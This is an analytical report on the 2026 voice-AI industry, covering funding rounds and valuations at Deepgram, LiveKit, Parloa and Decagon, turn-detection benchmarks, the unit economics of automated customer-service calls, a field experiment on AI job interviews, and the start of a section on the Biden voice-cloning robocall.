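Mike Krieger, while he was Anthropic's chief product officer, doubted that voice would be the next main way people use computers. If he was right, ElevenLabs could beat every rival and still find the market smaller than it hoped.

The doubt is reasonable. A 300-word answer takes two minutes to hear at 150 words a minute, but a reader can skim it in a fraction of that time. Speech is also awkward in a shared office and poorly suited to tables, code or anything a person needs to check twice.

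Much of ElevenLabs' present business does not depend on people forming new habits. Many people already phone banks and clinics, listen to audiobooks, and watch dubbed films. An agent that answers a call replaces a person or a keypad menu. ElevenAgents also handles text chats, which gives the company some protection if customers would rather type.

The valuation is at greater risk. Staniszewski told the New York summit in November that conversational agents would become as essential to businesses as cloud computing or payments, and an investor who buys at $33 billion needs him to be nearly right. Under the assumptions used earlier, ElevenLabs would have to reach about $15 billion of ARR within five years to justify that price. Answering the phone calls that companies already receive might produce a large part of that revenue, but if Krieger is right, ElevenLabs would have to earn the rest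 from customers who prefer to read.

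## Deepgram and LiveKit: funding for the suppliers of voice software

Many of the companies that compete with ElevenLabs for business phone calls buy their speech software from someone else. Deepgram sells them transcription, and LiveKit carries their audio and runs their agents. Both raised money in January 2026 at valuations of $1 billion or more.

### Deepgram's round

On 13 January Deepgram announced a $130 million Series C at a $1.3 billion valuation. AVP, an investment firm that backs technology companies in Europe and North America, led the round. Investors bought 10 percent of Deepgram if the valuation is post-money, or 9.1 percent if it is pre-money, about twice the share that ElevenLabs sold in its Series D.

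All of Deepgram's major existing investors took part, including Tiger Global, funds managed by BlackRock, and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. Twilio, SAP, ServiceNow Ventures and Citi Ventures also bought shares. Twilio uses Deepgram's speech recognition in its own voice-agent service. The Twilio executive who praises Deepgram in the announcement therefore represents both a customer and a shareholder, a dual role that Deutsche Telekom has at ElevenLabs.

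Chief executive Scott Stephenson said Deepgram became cash-flow positive in 2025 and didn't need the money, according to eWeek's *Voice AI Deepgram Hits $1.3B Unicorn Status with $130M Funding* (2026). Cash-flow positive means more cash came in than went out, which is easier to achieve than a profit. For example, customers on Deepgram's middle plan prepay at least $4,000 a year, so Deepgram receives some cash before it has done the work.

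### What a minute of transcription earns

Deepgram mostly charges by the minute. A developer sends audio to its servers and gets text back, at a list price of 0.77 cents a minute for live speech and 0.43 cents for recordings, according to Sacra. Customers with strict security rules can run the models on their own machines. *Deepgram targets voice AI on air-gapped laptops* (Faye, 2026) reported that by October Deepgram was also working towards models that run on laptops with no network connection.

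Deepgram gave no revenue figure with the round. Sacra estimates its annualised revenue at $28 million at the end of 2024, $60 million at the end of 2025 and $100 million in August 2026. On these estimates, the January valuation was about 22 times annualised revenue at the end of 2025, compared with 33 times ARR for ElevenLabs three weeks later. Faster growth explains some of the gap, since ElevenLabs' ARR rose by more than 150 percent in 2025 and Deepgram's revenue by 114 percent. The January valuation was 13 times Deepgram's annualised revenue in August.

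By Sacra's estimates, Deepgram grew 115 percent in 2024, 114 percent in 2025 and at an annualized rate of roughly 115 percent in the first eight months of 2026. Few companies grow that evenly, so Sacra may have produced the later figures by extending an earlier trend.

The volume of audio Deepgram has processed provides a rough check on Sacra's revenue estimates. By January, the company had processed more than 50,000 years of audio, or about 26 billion minutes, which would have cost customers $113 million at the list price for recordings. Sacra's estimates imply revenue of about $65 million over 2024 and 2025, plus smaller amounts in earlier years. The two figures are consistent if large customers get substantial discounts.

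In January Deepgram counted more than 1,300 organisations building on its software. Sacra estimated that they spent an average of $46,000 a year, enough for 500,000 minutes of live transcription a month at list price. By late October, according to *‘Keeping Pipecat open was fundamental’* (Dina, 2026), Deepgram put the number of organisations using its speech models in production at more than 5,000. If both counts measure the same thing, average spending fell by roughly half, but Deepgram may have changed its definition. Its count of developers, 200,000, has not changed since 2024.

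A low price per minute partly protects Deepgram from cheaper rivals. An agent business with a million minutes of calls a month pays $7,700 for live transcription, so switching to a supplier at half the price would save it $3,850 a month. That may not justify the work of testing a replacement. But the low price also limits what Deepgram can earn from each call, so it has good reason to sell more of the chain.

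Deepgram's Voice Agent API, which combines transcription, a language model and a synthetic voice, costs $4.50 an hour, or 7.5 cents a minute, almost ten times the price of transcription alone. Its margin is probably lower because it requires more computing. Sacra put the company's gross margin above 85 percent in 2024. At that margin, Deepgram would earn a gross profit of about 0.65 cents on a minute of transcription. Even at a margin of only 40 percent, it would earn 3 cents on a minute of the agent service.

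### How Flux decides that a caller has finished

Deepgram's *Introducing Flux* (2025) announced a speech-to-text model that also detects when a speaker's turn has ended. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Trade-off Was in the Labels*, explain why a speech recogniser is well suited to this task. Pauses within a turn are often longer than the gaps between turns, so no silence timer suits every caller. Whether the words so far form a complete thought is a better cue, and a recogniser already picks up much of this information in order to predict the next word.

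As audio arrives, Flux transcribes it and scores its confidence that the speaker has finished. The score should stay low after "because..." and rise after "Thanks so much." By default, the turn ends when the score reaches 0.7, according to Deepgram's *End-of-turn detection parameters*. If the score never gets that high, the turn ends after five seconds of silence. A developer can raise the threshold to 0.85 for medical dictation, where a cut-off sentence is worse than a slow response, or lower it for quick customer service.

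An "eager" setting adds a second, lower threshold. When the score passes 0.4, for instance, the agent sends the transcript to the language model and prepares a reply but does not play it. If the caller keeps talking, the agent discards the reply. Deepgram says this gives the agent a head start of 150 to 250 ms but increases calls to the language model by 50 to 70 percent. *Eager end-of-turn enabled by default for Deepgram Flux STT* (2026), from Telnyx, a telecoms company that uses the feature, reports a median saving of about 150 ms.

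In Deepgram's own tests, Flux reduced false interruptions by about 30 percent. LiveKit, which released a competing detector in June 2026, provides more convincing evidence. Its *Solving end of turn detection* introduced an open benchmark with recordings of real users in 14 languages. The benchmark measures how often a detector cuts a speaker off when it must respond within 300 ms. The figures below come from StreamingMeme's *LiveKit Turn Detector v1 fuses acoustic and semantic cues for voice AI* (2026) and from *TurnWave*, a page about another detector.

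| Detector | False cut-offs at 300 ms |
|---|---:|
| Silence detection alone | 55.6% |
| Pipecat's Smart Turn v3.2 | 35.2% |
| Deepgram Flux | 12.9% |
| LiveKit Turn Detector v1 | 9.9% |

LiveKit designed the test, so its own model's narrow lead over Flux is weak evidence that the model is better. Flux's large lead over silence detection is more credible, because LiveKit had no reason to favor a competitor.

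LiveKit's detector did worse in the freight negotiations. Popoca Moran and colleagues used a smaller version of it, which classified the haulier as still speaking in 31 percent of replies and waited 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 0.6. Codebridge, a software agency, tested products from Deepgram, LiveKit, ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Google on a sentence with a 680 ms pause in the middle and found no clean pass in more than 65 attempts. The test used only one awkward sentence, but people do pause like that when they check a calendar.

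Deepgram may not keep its advantage in turn detection for long. Li and Shi added the same ability to a small open model from Alibaba, using about 20,000 synthetic examples and a few hours on one graphics processor, and published their full method. Their version caught 97 percent of turn endings, with a median delay of 0.39 seconds. They call it a research prototype, and their test is not comparable with LiveKit's.

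### ElevenLabs is ahead on accuracy

Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a word error rate of 6.7 percent for Nova-3, which Deepgram calls the most accurate live transcription model in the world. The rate was 7.4 percent for Deepgram's Flux and 3.6 percent for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime. At 150 words a minute, that is ten or eleven mistakes a minute for Deepgram's models and about five for Scribe. Scribe's list price of 0.65 cents a minute is also lower than Nova-3's.

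Given these error rates, Deepgram's good result in the combined test of accuracy and delay must come from its speed. Scribe's delay was only 0.14 seconds, so any speed advantage Deepgram has over it is small.

An average error rate can also hide the mistakes that cost money. In the freight tests, Nova-3 got 5 to 6 percent of all words wrong, but its error rate on sums of money was more than twice as high. A customer that takes orders or payments would learn more from a test on its own calls than from either company's ranking.

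### OfOne and the drive-through

Deepgram built Deepgram for Restaurants around OfOne, a maker of ordering agents that it bought in January. Deepgram reported that OfOne "consistently delivered more than 95% containment", which normally means the agent completes more than 95 percent of orders without help from staff. At a restaurant that serves 600 cars a day, staff would have to step in for up to 30 cars.

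An order the agent closes counts as contained even if the agent heard "no onions" as "more onions," so the containment figure does not measure whether customers get the right food. Deepgram did not name the restaurant chains or say how many orders the figure covers.

Taco Bell and McDonald's have both pulled back from voice ordering, according to SiliconANGLE. Stephenson told the site that drive-throughs are an extremely difficult acoustic environment, and that a supplier has to work on site to get both the models and the infrastructure right. OfOne gives Deepgram a place to do that, but Deepgram will also have to deal with menus, headsets and restaurant managers, which a company that sells transcription by the minute can mostly avoid.

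### LiveKit's round and what it sells

LiveKit (2026) announced on 22 January that it had raised $100 million in a Series C led by Index Ventures, at a $1 billion valuation. Salesforce Ventures joined as a new investor, alongside existing investors Altimeter, Redpoint and Hanabi Capital.

LiveKit mainly carries live audio between a caller and an AI agent. When part of a web page is lost in transit, the sender transmits it again and the reader hardly notices. In a conversation, the resent audio may arrive too late to be useful. LiveKit therefore uses WebRTC, a standard for live audio and video that lets playback continue when some data is lost.

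Suppose each packet holds 20 ms of sound and one gets lost. The receiving software can rebuild it from a rough copy in the next packet, if the sender included one, or fill the gap with sound similar to what came just before. Listeners rarely notice 20 ms of approximate sound, while waiting for a new copy could stop the audio for 100 ms or more. The software also buffers a few packets so that uneven arrival times do not make the voice stutter.

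Distance adds delay that software can't remove, so LiveKit runs data centres around the world and advertises a network designed for delays below 100 ms. In checks before the freight tests, sound took about 137 ms to travel from the researchers' computer to LiveKit's server and 118 ms to come back. Excluding transit time, the delays of the LiveKit and Pipecat agents differed by only 25 ms. The frameworks themselves add very little delay, so a customer can choose between them on network, features and price.

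When a caller interrupts, the software has to stop the agent's voice, discard the audio still waiting to play and cancel any text the language model is still writing, all at once. It should also cut the record of the conversation back to the words the caller heard. Otherwise the model may respond as if the caller had heard a price that the agent never said. With the default settings used in the freight tests, LiveKit's agent stopped after half a second of any speech, which is why a murmured "ok" could silence it.

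LiveKit also runs the agents. It explains that a voice agent has to keep track of a call for minutes or hours, while a web server can handle each click separately. When operators update the software, they must let current calls finish on the old version. They also need spare capacity for when many people call at once. LiveKit's hosted service handles this work and stores recordings, transcripts and timings so that developers can diagnose problems.

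### Free software and a paid network

Anyone can download LiveKit's framework and run it without paying the company. The agent software gets more than a million downloads a month, although such counts usually include automated installations. LiveKit earns money from LiveKit Cloud, its hosted version.

Skill Store 33's *Building Livekit Agents*, a set of instructions that LiveKit wrote for coding assistants, describes how LiveKit's cloud service differs from its free version. Cloud customers get a managed network and can reach models from many suppliers through LiveKit. Users of the free version run their own servers and need a separate account with each model supplier. Customers can also run the agent themselves while using LiveKit's network.

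A startup might build a prototype with the free version and start paying when it has callers in several countries and nobody to fix a server at night. LiveKit spends little to win that customer because the developers already know the software. But the free version limits what LiveKit can charge, since a large customer can hire engineers to run it instead of paying LiveKit.

Reselling models gives LiveKit a second source of income and some power over its suppliers. In August it added a speech-to-text model from Speechmatics, a British competitor of Deepgram. Developers can switch to it in under a minute, according to The Datatech Times' *Speechmatics and LiveKit integrate to close voice agent accuracy gap* (2026). Deepgram can keep its price up more easily when changing suppliers takes effort, and LiveKit removes much of that effort.

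LiveKit published no revenue figure with the round, so its revenue multiple can't be calculated. It reported billions of calls a year but not how long they last or what customers pay for them. At Deepgram's multiple of 22, a $1 billion valuation would correspond to about $46 million of annualised revenue. LiveKit's investors may have used a very different multiple, especially if they were paying mainly for its position with developers.

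### OpenAI and xAI

LiveKit modelled its agent framework on its work for ChatGPT's voice mode. It names OpenAI and xAI as customers, alongside Salesforce, Spotify and Coursera. OpenAI's use of LiveKit is good evidence for other developers that the technology can handle heavy traffic. LiveKit has not detailed its work for xAI or disclosed how much of its revenue comes from OpenAI or xAI.

Both labs have the engineers to replace LiveKit. Developers can already use OpenAI's voice models without it, and Popoca Moran and colleagues connected to GPT-Live-1 using a small program of their own. If a few large customers account for most of LiveKit's billions of calls, losing one would hurt its business.

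LiveKit is nevertheless safer than Deepgram if single speech-to-speech models replace the chain, because the models' audio still has to reach the caller. LiveKit's *Turn detection and interruption handling* already lists these models as an option, alongside Deepgram Flux and LiveKit's own detector.

### Deepgram buys a competitor to LiveKit

On 29 October Deepgram (2026) announced that it was buying Daily, the company behind Pipecat. Daily runs a network for live audio and video with 75 points of presence, where customers' traffic enters the network. Deepgram and LiveKit were launch partners for Flux a year earlier, but the deal makes them direct competitors. Neither side disclosed the price, so it is unclear how much of the money Deepgram raised in January was used for the purchase. Daily had raised more than $62 million.

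Pipecat will stay free, and an independent foundation will look after it. Dina reports that the foundation's steering committee will include competitors of Deepgram. They have reason to want a say, because a framework's owner could make its own models the easiest to use. Deepgram also has reason to keep Pipecat neutral, because developers who suspect favouritism can move to LiveKit. But Sacra points out that people who use a free framework may never buy anything from its owner.

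Deepgram also introduced an open protocol, the Real-Time Context Standard, to fix a weakness of the chain. A transcript loses the caller's tone, so a language model can't tell a whisper from a shout. The protocol sends that information along with the words, includes instructions for the language model on how to use it, and adds directions for how the reply should sound. An agent could then answer a whisper quietly, or ask again when a word was unclear. If the protocol works, developers would have less reason to switch to a single speech-to-speech model, and Deepgram would keep selling them transcription.

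Mehta (2026) argues in *Why Deepgram's acquisition of Pipecat maker is a big deal* that making models may not be enough for a voice company in the long run. ElevenLabs' lower error rate and price support that view. Other suppliers are also combining. In early October, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Seattle voice AI startup Ultravox, formerly known as Fixie, acquired by Inworld* that the voice company Inworld had bought Ultravox, which makes speech models that handle turn-taking and interruptions.

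### Where they meet ElevenLabs

Deepgram competes with ElevenLabs in transcription, synthetic voices and agent platforms. It also supplies Decagon, Sierra and Vapi, whose products compete with ElevenAgents. When one of these companies loses a contract to ElevenLabs, Deepgram can lose the transcription minutes too.

LiveKit's framework competes with ElevenAgents, but developers also buy ElevenLabs voices through it. ElevenLabs' chief executive, Staniszewski, has personally invested in LiveKit, and Salesforce's venture arm owns shares in both companies. A developer who uses LiveKit Cloud with Deepgram's Flux and an ElevenLabs voice brings in revenue for all three companies, while a customer who chooses ElevenAgents can get the transcription, voice and agent software from ElevenLabs alone.

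## Parloa and Decagon: funding for automated customer service

Parloa and Decagon sell large businesses finished AI agents for customer service, while Deepgram and LiveKit supply parts for building such agents. Parloa and Decagon each tripled their valuations in funding rounds announced in January 2026. The businesses that buy these agents hope to spend much less on staff without annoying callers.

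### Parloa's $350 million

Malte Kosub and Stefan Ostwald founded Parloa in Berlin in 2018. Companies use its platform to design voice and chat agents and run them alongside human staff in contact centres, according to Sacra's *Parloa*. Founders' Daily Briefing's *Parloa raises $350M* (2026) names Allianz, Booking.com and SAP as customers.

On 15 January Parloa (2026) announced a $350 million Series D at a $3 billion valuation. The round, led by General Catalyst, supplied about 60 percent of all the money Parloa had raised. General Catalyst and the four other investors Parloa named already owned shares, according to Tech.eu's *Parloa raises $350M, tripling valuation to $3BN* (2026). As with ElevenLabs' first tender offer, there is little sign that an outside investor tested the price, although the size of the investment suggests that the existing shareholders believed it was justified.

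The previous round had valued Parloa at $1 billion. Taylor Wessing (2026), which represented General Catalyst, and Sacra both date that valuation to May 2025, eight months before the new round. Reuters' *German AI startup Parloa triples valuation to $3 billion in latest fundraise* (2026) puts the previous round in July. If both valuations are post-money, the shares that existed before the new round rose in value from $1 billion to $2.65 billion, which is not quite triple.

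Parloa's revenue is less well documented than Decagon's, so its revenue multiple is uncertain. Investors paid 60 times ARR if Parloa's ARR was $50 million, or 30 times if it was $100 million. Only the lower multiple would be close to what ElevenLabs' investors paid in February.

Parloa's main announcements later in the year were deals with companies that could help it sell or install its agents. In June Parloa (2026) partnered with Alvaria, which makes software for outbound calls. In October it partnered with TELUS Digital (2026), which also runs customer service for other businesses. Clients buy the platform from Parloa and hire TELUS Digital separately to connect and maintain it, as EconoTimes' *TELUS Digital Partners With Parloa to Deploy Customer-Service AI Agents* (2026) explains. Parloa (2026) announced that SAP began selling the platform later that month as an extension to its own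 software. SAP can introduce Parloa to thousands of large companies, but it presumably keeps part of the price.

### Decagon's $250 million

Jesse Zhang and Ashwin Sreenivas founded Decagon in 2023. Its agents answer customers by chat, phone, email and text message, and can take actions such as refunding an order or cancelling a subscription. A client's staff write rules in ordinary language, such as when to offer a refund and what to check first, and Decagon's software turns them into structured steps. *Decagon AI Review 2026* (Díaz, 2026) reports that Zhang has said about 90 percent of the work runs on open-source models that Decagon has trained further. That makes Decagon less dependent than ElevenLabs on OpenAI and Anthropic.

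Decagon (2026) announced its $250 million Series D in a post dated 27 January and issued a press release the next day. Coatue and Index Ventures led the round at a valuation of $4.5 billion. That figure includes the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Customer Support Startup Decagon Valued at $4.5 Billion* (2026), so the investors bought about 5.6 percent of the company. Both lead investors were new to Decagon, so they had no older shares to mark up, unlike the investors who set Parloa's price.

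Decagon said it had added more than 100 large customers in its latest financial year, including Avis Budget Group, Block and Deutsche Telekom. Decagon listed Deutsche Telekom's investment arm, T.Capital, among its existing shareholders, so Deutsche Telekom is both a customer and an investor here too.

Investors paid a far higher multiple of revenue for Decagon than for ElevenLabs. Asplund's *Decagon vs Sierra* puts Decagon's annualised revenue at $10 million at the end of 2024 and $35 million in November 2025. Decagon's $4.5 billion valuation was 129 times the November figure. AI Engineer's *AI customer service* cites a Sacra estimate of $100 million for July 2026. If revenue grew smoothly between November and July, it was $50 million to $57 million when the round was announced, and the multiple was about 80 to 90. On the July estimate, the same valuation was 45 times revenue, still above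 the 33 times ARR that ElevenLabs' investors paid in February.

Contract data in Díaz's review helps check these outside estimates. Vendr, a firm that helps companies buy software, puts Decagon's median contract at $432,750 a year and the largest in its data at $923,183. At the median, $100 million of revenue would take about 230 customers. Decagon has disclosed only that it has more than 100 large customers, so to reach that revenue it would need either many more customers or some that pay more than any in Vendr's data.

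Later in 2026, Decagon let its roughly 300 employees sell some of their shares at the January price, according to AI Productivity. Then, on 13 October, Business Insider reported that Decagon had hired a bank to look for buyers and had held early talks with several companies, including the business software company ServiceNow. *AI Agent 新創 Decagon 傳洽談出售，ServiceNow 考慮出手* (何, 2026) adds that Decagon might raise another round if it isn't sold. ServiceNow denied any interest the same day, according to *ServiceNow Denies Reports of Takeover Interest in AI Agent Startup Decagon* (PYMNTS, 2026).

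Decagon's revenue had nearly tripled in eight months, and companies growing that fast don't usually need to sell. But larger software companies had already bought two of its competitors in 2026, and they can bundle an agent with the customer records it needs. Its rival Sierra was also pulling ahead. In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported Sierra's round at a $30 billion valuation in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*. Decagon may also have hired a bank to find out what a buyer would pay before asking investors for more money.

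### What an automated call costs

Decagon's clients can pay a fixed rate for every conversation, with volume discounts, or a higher rate for each case the agent resolves without human help, according to Sacra. Decagon publishes no price list. Díaz uses an estimate of 99 cents a conversation plus a platform fee of about $50,000 a year. The true price may be lower, because the estimate comes from Quiq, a competitor, and Díaz works for another competitor, Aissist. A long phone call could also cost more than a short chat.

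A client with a million calls a year would pay $1.04 a call on these terms, including the fee. The saving depends on what a human-handled call costs and on how many calls the agent passes to staff:

Average cost per call = price of the agent + share passed to staff × cost of a staff call

If an American employee costs $30 an hour, including taxes, benefits and management, and handles six calls an hour, each call costs $5. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports monthly pay of $280 to $435 for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The top of that range is $2.72 an hour for a 160-hour month. If the client pays three times that to cover management, premises and the outsourcing company's profit, a call costs about $1.36 at the same six calls an hour.

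Asplund writes that Decagon handles 70 to 75 percent of conversations without staff. The table uses 70 percent.

| Cost per call | Staff in the United States | Staff in the Philippines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff answer every call | $5.00 | $1.36 |
| Agent answers first | $1.04 | $1.04 |
| Staff time for the 30% passed on | $1.50 | $0.41 |
| Average with the agent | $2.54 | $1.45 |
| Change | −49% | +7% |

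Automating 70 percent of calls would cut the American company's costs by about half, but would slightly raise costs for a company that already uses a Philippine call centre. According to Sacra's *Decagon Focuses on End-to-End Resolution*, AI support often costs about 10 percent as much as human handling. If an AI call costs $1.04, that ratio requires a staff call to cost more than $10, and it excludes the cost of the calls that staff still have to take.

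Lower agent prices would change the second column most. If the agent cost 40 cents a call, the most ElevenLabs can be earning per conversation on average, the Philippine average would fall to 81 cents, a saving of 40 percent. The calls the agent passes to staff are likely to be the difficult ones. If they take staff 50 percent longer than the average call, the American saving falls from 49 to 34 percent.

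Small customers pay more per resolved case because of the platform fee. In Díaz's example, a company with 3,000 conversations a month and a 70 percent resolution rate pays $3.40 for each resolved case, while the client with a million calls pays $1.49.

Paying per resolved case moves some of the risk to the supplier. At $1.49 per resolution, both payment methods cost the large client the same if the agent resolves 70 percent of calls. If it resolves only half, paying per conversation costs $2.08 per resolved case, while paying per resolution still costs $1.49. But under per-resolution pricing, the supplier earns more whenever a doubtful case counts as resolved, so the contract has to define resolution carefully.

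### How a call can be contained but not resolved

The containment rate, which Deepgram quoted for its drive-through agent, is the share of conversations that end without a transfer to staff. The resolution rate is the share in which the customer's problem is solved. Software can count transfers, but someone has to find out what happened afterwards to measure resolution. The 70 to 75 percent that Asplund gives for Decagon is, strictly speaking, a containment rate.

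Suppose a customer phones about a duplicate charge on her bill. The agent finds the account, apologises and promises a refund, but its request to the billing system fails. She thanks the agent and hangs up. The call counts as contained, and she might even give it five stars, but the refund never arrives and she calls again ten days later. Another customer with the same problem gives up after the agent misunderstands him three times. His call also counts as contained, as do the freight negotiations in which an agent mistook a murmured "ok" for a deal.

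The containment rate can also understate how much an AI agent accomplishes. An agent may collect all the details of an insurance claim and pass them to an employee, who approves the payment in a minute. The call lowers the containment rate, even though the customer got what he wanted and the agent did most of the work.

The difference can be expensive. Suppose that, of every 100 calls to the American company, the agent contains 70 but 10 of those callers still have their problem. If they call back and go through the agent again before reaching a person, that adds $60 to the cost of the original 100 calls, and the saving drops from 49 to 37 percent. Staff also leave some problems unsolved, so a fair test would compare how often customers call back after speaking to the agent and after speaking to staff. Checking a sample of promised refunds against the billing records would catch errors that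 customers haven't noticed yet.

### An experiment with 70,000 job applications

The best evidence on whether voice agents can do real work comes from hiring. Brian Jabarian of the University of Chicago and Luca Henkel of Erasmus University Rotterdam worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company owned by the call-centre operator Teleperformance. PSG was hiring entry-level customer service workers in the Philippines for American and European clients.

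It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with a voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose. Because assignment was random, differences in results between the first two groups should come from the interviews and not from the applicants.

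The agent, called Anna AI, told applicants at the start that it was software. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, such as work experience and willingness to commute, and it could ask follow-up questions. A full interview lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

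| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | Voice agent | Relative difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. The voice agent led to eight more people in work after a month for every 1,000 applicants. The company's recruiters had expected otherwise. 61 percent of them had predicted that the agent would conduct worse interviews, and only 15 percent had predicted that it would lead to more job offers.

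One explanation, based on the transcripts, is that the agent's interviews gave the person making the hiring decision more information. Half of them covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters often ended a call early after deciding that an applicant was unsuitable, while the agent usually carried on.

A second explanation is speed, since applicants could talk to the agent as soon as they received the invitation. Many had applied to several recruitment companies at once, so some of the extra people who started work may have heard from PSG before a competitor called. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a better interview from the effect of an earlier one, though an employer benefits either way. A call centre that answers without a queue would have a similar advantage.

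Recruiters may also have judged the two groups differently, because they knew who had conducted each interview and assessed their own conversations in one group but recordings of the agent's in the other. If they were merely more lenient towards the second group, its hires should have been worse, but among applicants who accepted an offer, 60 percent of those interviewed by the agent were still employed after a month, compared with 57 percent of the others. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, also found no drop in the productivity of the people hired.

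### Applicants' reactions, and the failures

When applicants could choose between a voice agent and a person, 78 percent of those who made a choice picked the voice agent, probably in large part for convenience. Those who chose a person scored somewhat higher on the tests, so a company that offers the choice may find that its stronger applicants prefer to speak to staff.

Applicants were about equally willing to recommend the company after either kind of interview, with average scores of 8.97 for the agent and 8.84 for recruiters on a ten-point scale. They found the agent less natural, but fewer of those it interviewed reported gender discrimination (3.3 percent, compared with 6 percent for recruiters). Only 14 percent of the people invited to take the survey completed it, and those who hung up in frustration may have been less likely to answer.

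The agent had technical failures in 7 percent of its interviews, and in another 5 percent the applicant refused to keep talking to software. A further 12 percent of applicants were distracted or unresponsive, compared with 7 percent of those who spoke to a recruiter. The average result was better despite these failures, but a bank could not ignore technical failures in 7 percent of its customer calls.

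Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the agent's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. This offsets some of the time they saved by not conducting the interviews themselves.

Jabarian and Henkel declared no financial conflict of interest during the study. After it ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG and renewed the research partnership for five years. They registered the experiment in advance, which limited their freedom to pick flattering results, but repeating it at an unconnected company would still be valuable.

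The larger uncertainty is how far the result applies to customer service. In an interview, the agent asks most of the questions, and the applicant wants a job and has good reason to be patient. In a service call, the customer sets the subject, may be angry, and usually wants the agent to change something in a company's records, whereas PSG's agent only collected information. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which AI agents were less effective than people at collecting debts by phone, a task in which the person called would rather not cooperate. *Voice AI in Firms* is strong evidence that a voice agent can conduct tens of thousands of structured conversations, but much weaker evidence that it can resolve a disputed bill.

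### What ElevenLabs and its customers claim

ElevenLabs says that voice agents resolve issues 31 percent faster than chat agents. This compares two kinds of software, so a buyer can't use it to judge how either compares with human staff. The figure is also ambiguous. A case that takes ten minutes by chat would take 6.9 minutes by voice if "31 percent faster" means that the time falls by 31 percent, but 7.6 minutes if it means that the voice agent works at 1.31 times the speed.

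Some difference is expected, because most people talk faster than they type and a person in a chat may step away between messages. Customers also choose how to get in touch, so if they phone with urgent but simple questions and use chat for problems that need a screenshot, the phone agent would look faster even if it was no better at solving either kind. A shorter time also doesn't mean that more problems get solved.

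Success stories from ElevenLabs' customers, such as Revolut and Klarna, need the same caution. A company normally gives its AI agent the simple requests first and leaves disputed payments and bereavements to staff. The agent's calls will then be shorter on average than the staff's, even if it handles each type of request no faster than a person would. To measure the agent's effect, the company would have to assign similar callers at random to the agent or to staff, as PSG did with its applicants, and count repeat calls.

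Klarna's history is a reason to wait for such a test. In February 2024 it reported that a text assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and had cut the time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to under two. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality, and Klarna started recruiting people again. The assistant was text-based and from an earlier generation of software, so its problems may not apply to today's voice agents. But Klarna's first figures looked excellent and did not show the drop in quality.

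Independent tests from 2026 are more useful for measuring errors than customer satisfaction. The freight and bank-call studies used recorded or simulated callers, so they could not measure how satisfied live callers would be. Decagon averages 4.8 out of 5 across 29 reviews on the software site G2, according to Díaz, but the reviewers are businesses that bought the agent, not the people who had to talk to it.

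### The effect on call-centre work

About 17 million people work in contact centres worldwide, according to Founders' Daily Briefing, and Jabarian and Henkel put the customer service workforce in the Philippines at more than 1.5 million. Sacra reports that one Decagon client cut its support team by 80 percent. The client's size is unknown, and Sacra does not explain whether the company dismissed people or moved them to other work.

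Many employers will not need to dismiss anyone. Up to 60 percent of American call-centre workers leave each year, according to an estimate cited by Jabarian and Henkel, who report similar numbers for the Philippines. At that rate, a centre that stopped hiring would lose half its staff in about nine months. The resulting drop in vacancies would be harder to count than redundancies, and would affect people about to apply for the kind of job PSG's applicants wanted.

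PSG's recruiters were not optimistic about how AI would affect their work. In a company-wide survey after the experiment, 68 percent of respondents expected AI to affect them greatly, and only 12 percent expected the effect to be mostly good. So far the agent has taken over the interviews, while recruiters still make the decisions.

Low prices are the main attraction for buyers, but they also limit what suppliers can earn. If each of the 17 million workers costs an employer $10,000 a year, the total is $170 billion. AI agents that took over half of that work at a tenth of the cost would earn their suppliers a combined $8.5 billion a year. ElevenLabs alone needs about $5.1 billion of ARR by 2031 to give its February investors a 25 percent annual return, under the assumptions used earlier. The market could grow if companies answered calls they now discourage, or made calls that were never worth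 an employee's time. Otherwise suppliers would have to charge much more than a tenth of what staff cost, and in the Philippines they have little room to do so.

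## Voice cloning fraud and the rules on synthetic speech

Investors in ElevenLabs also took on the risks of voice cloning. An author can use the software to narrate a book in her own voice, but a stranger with a recording of her can use it to make that voice say things she never said. Most of the harm falls on the people deceived and the person imitated. Shareholders lose only if a court, a regulator or a worried customer costs the company money.

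### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, counted nearly 10,000 calls.

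Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, traced the recording to ElevenLabs' software. Its researchers removed noise and silence, cut the audio into 155 pieces of 250 ms and compared them with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems, as Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) explain in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*. ElevenLabs' own detection tool initially gave the phone recording a 2 percent chance of being synthetic or coming from ElevenLabs, but reported an 84 percent match for Pindrop's cleaned version.

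A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs had suspended the account behind the recording. The company said it could not comment on specific incidents. It had announced its $1.1 billion valuation that week.

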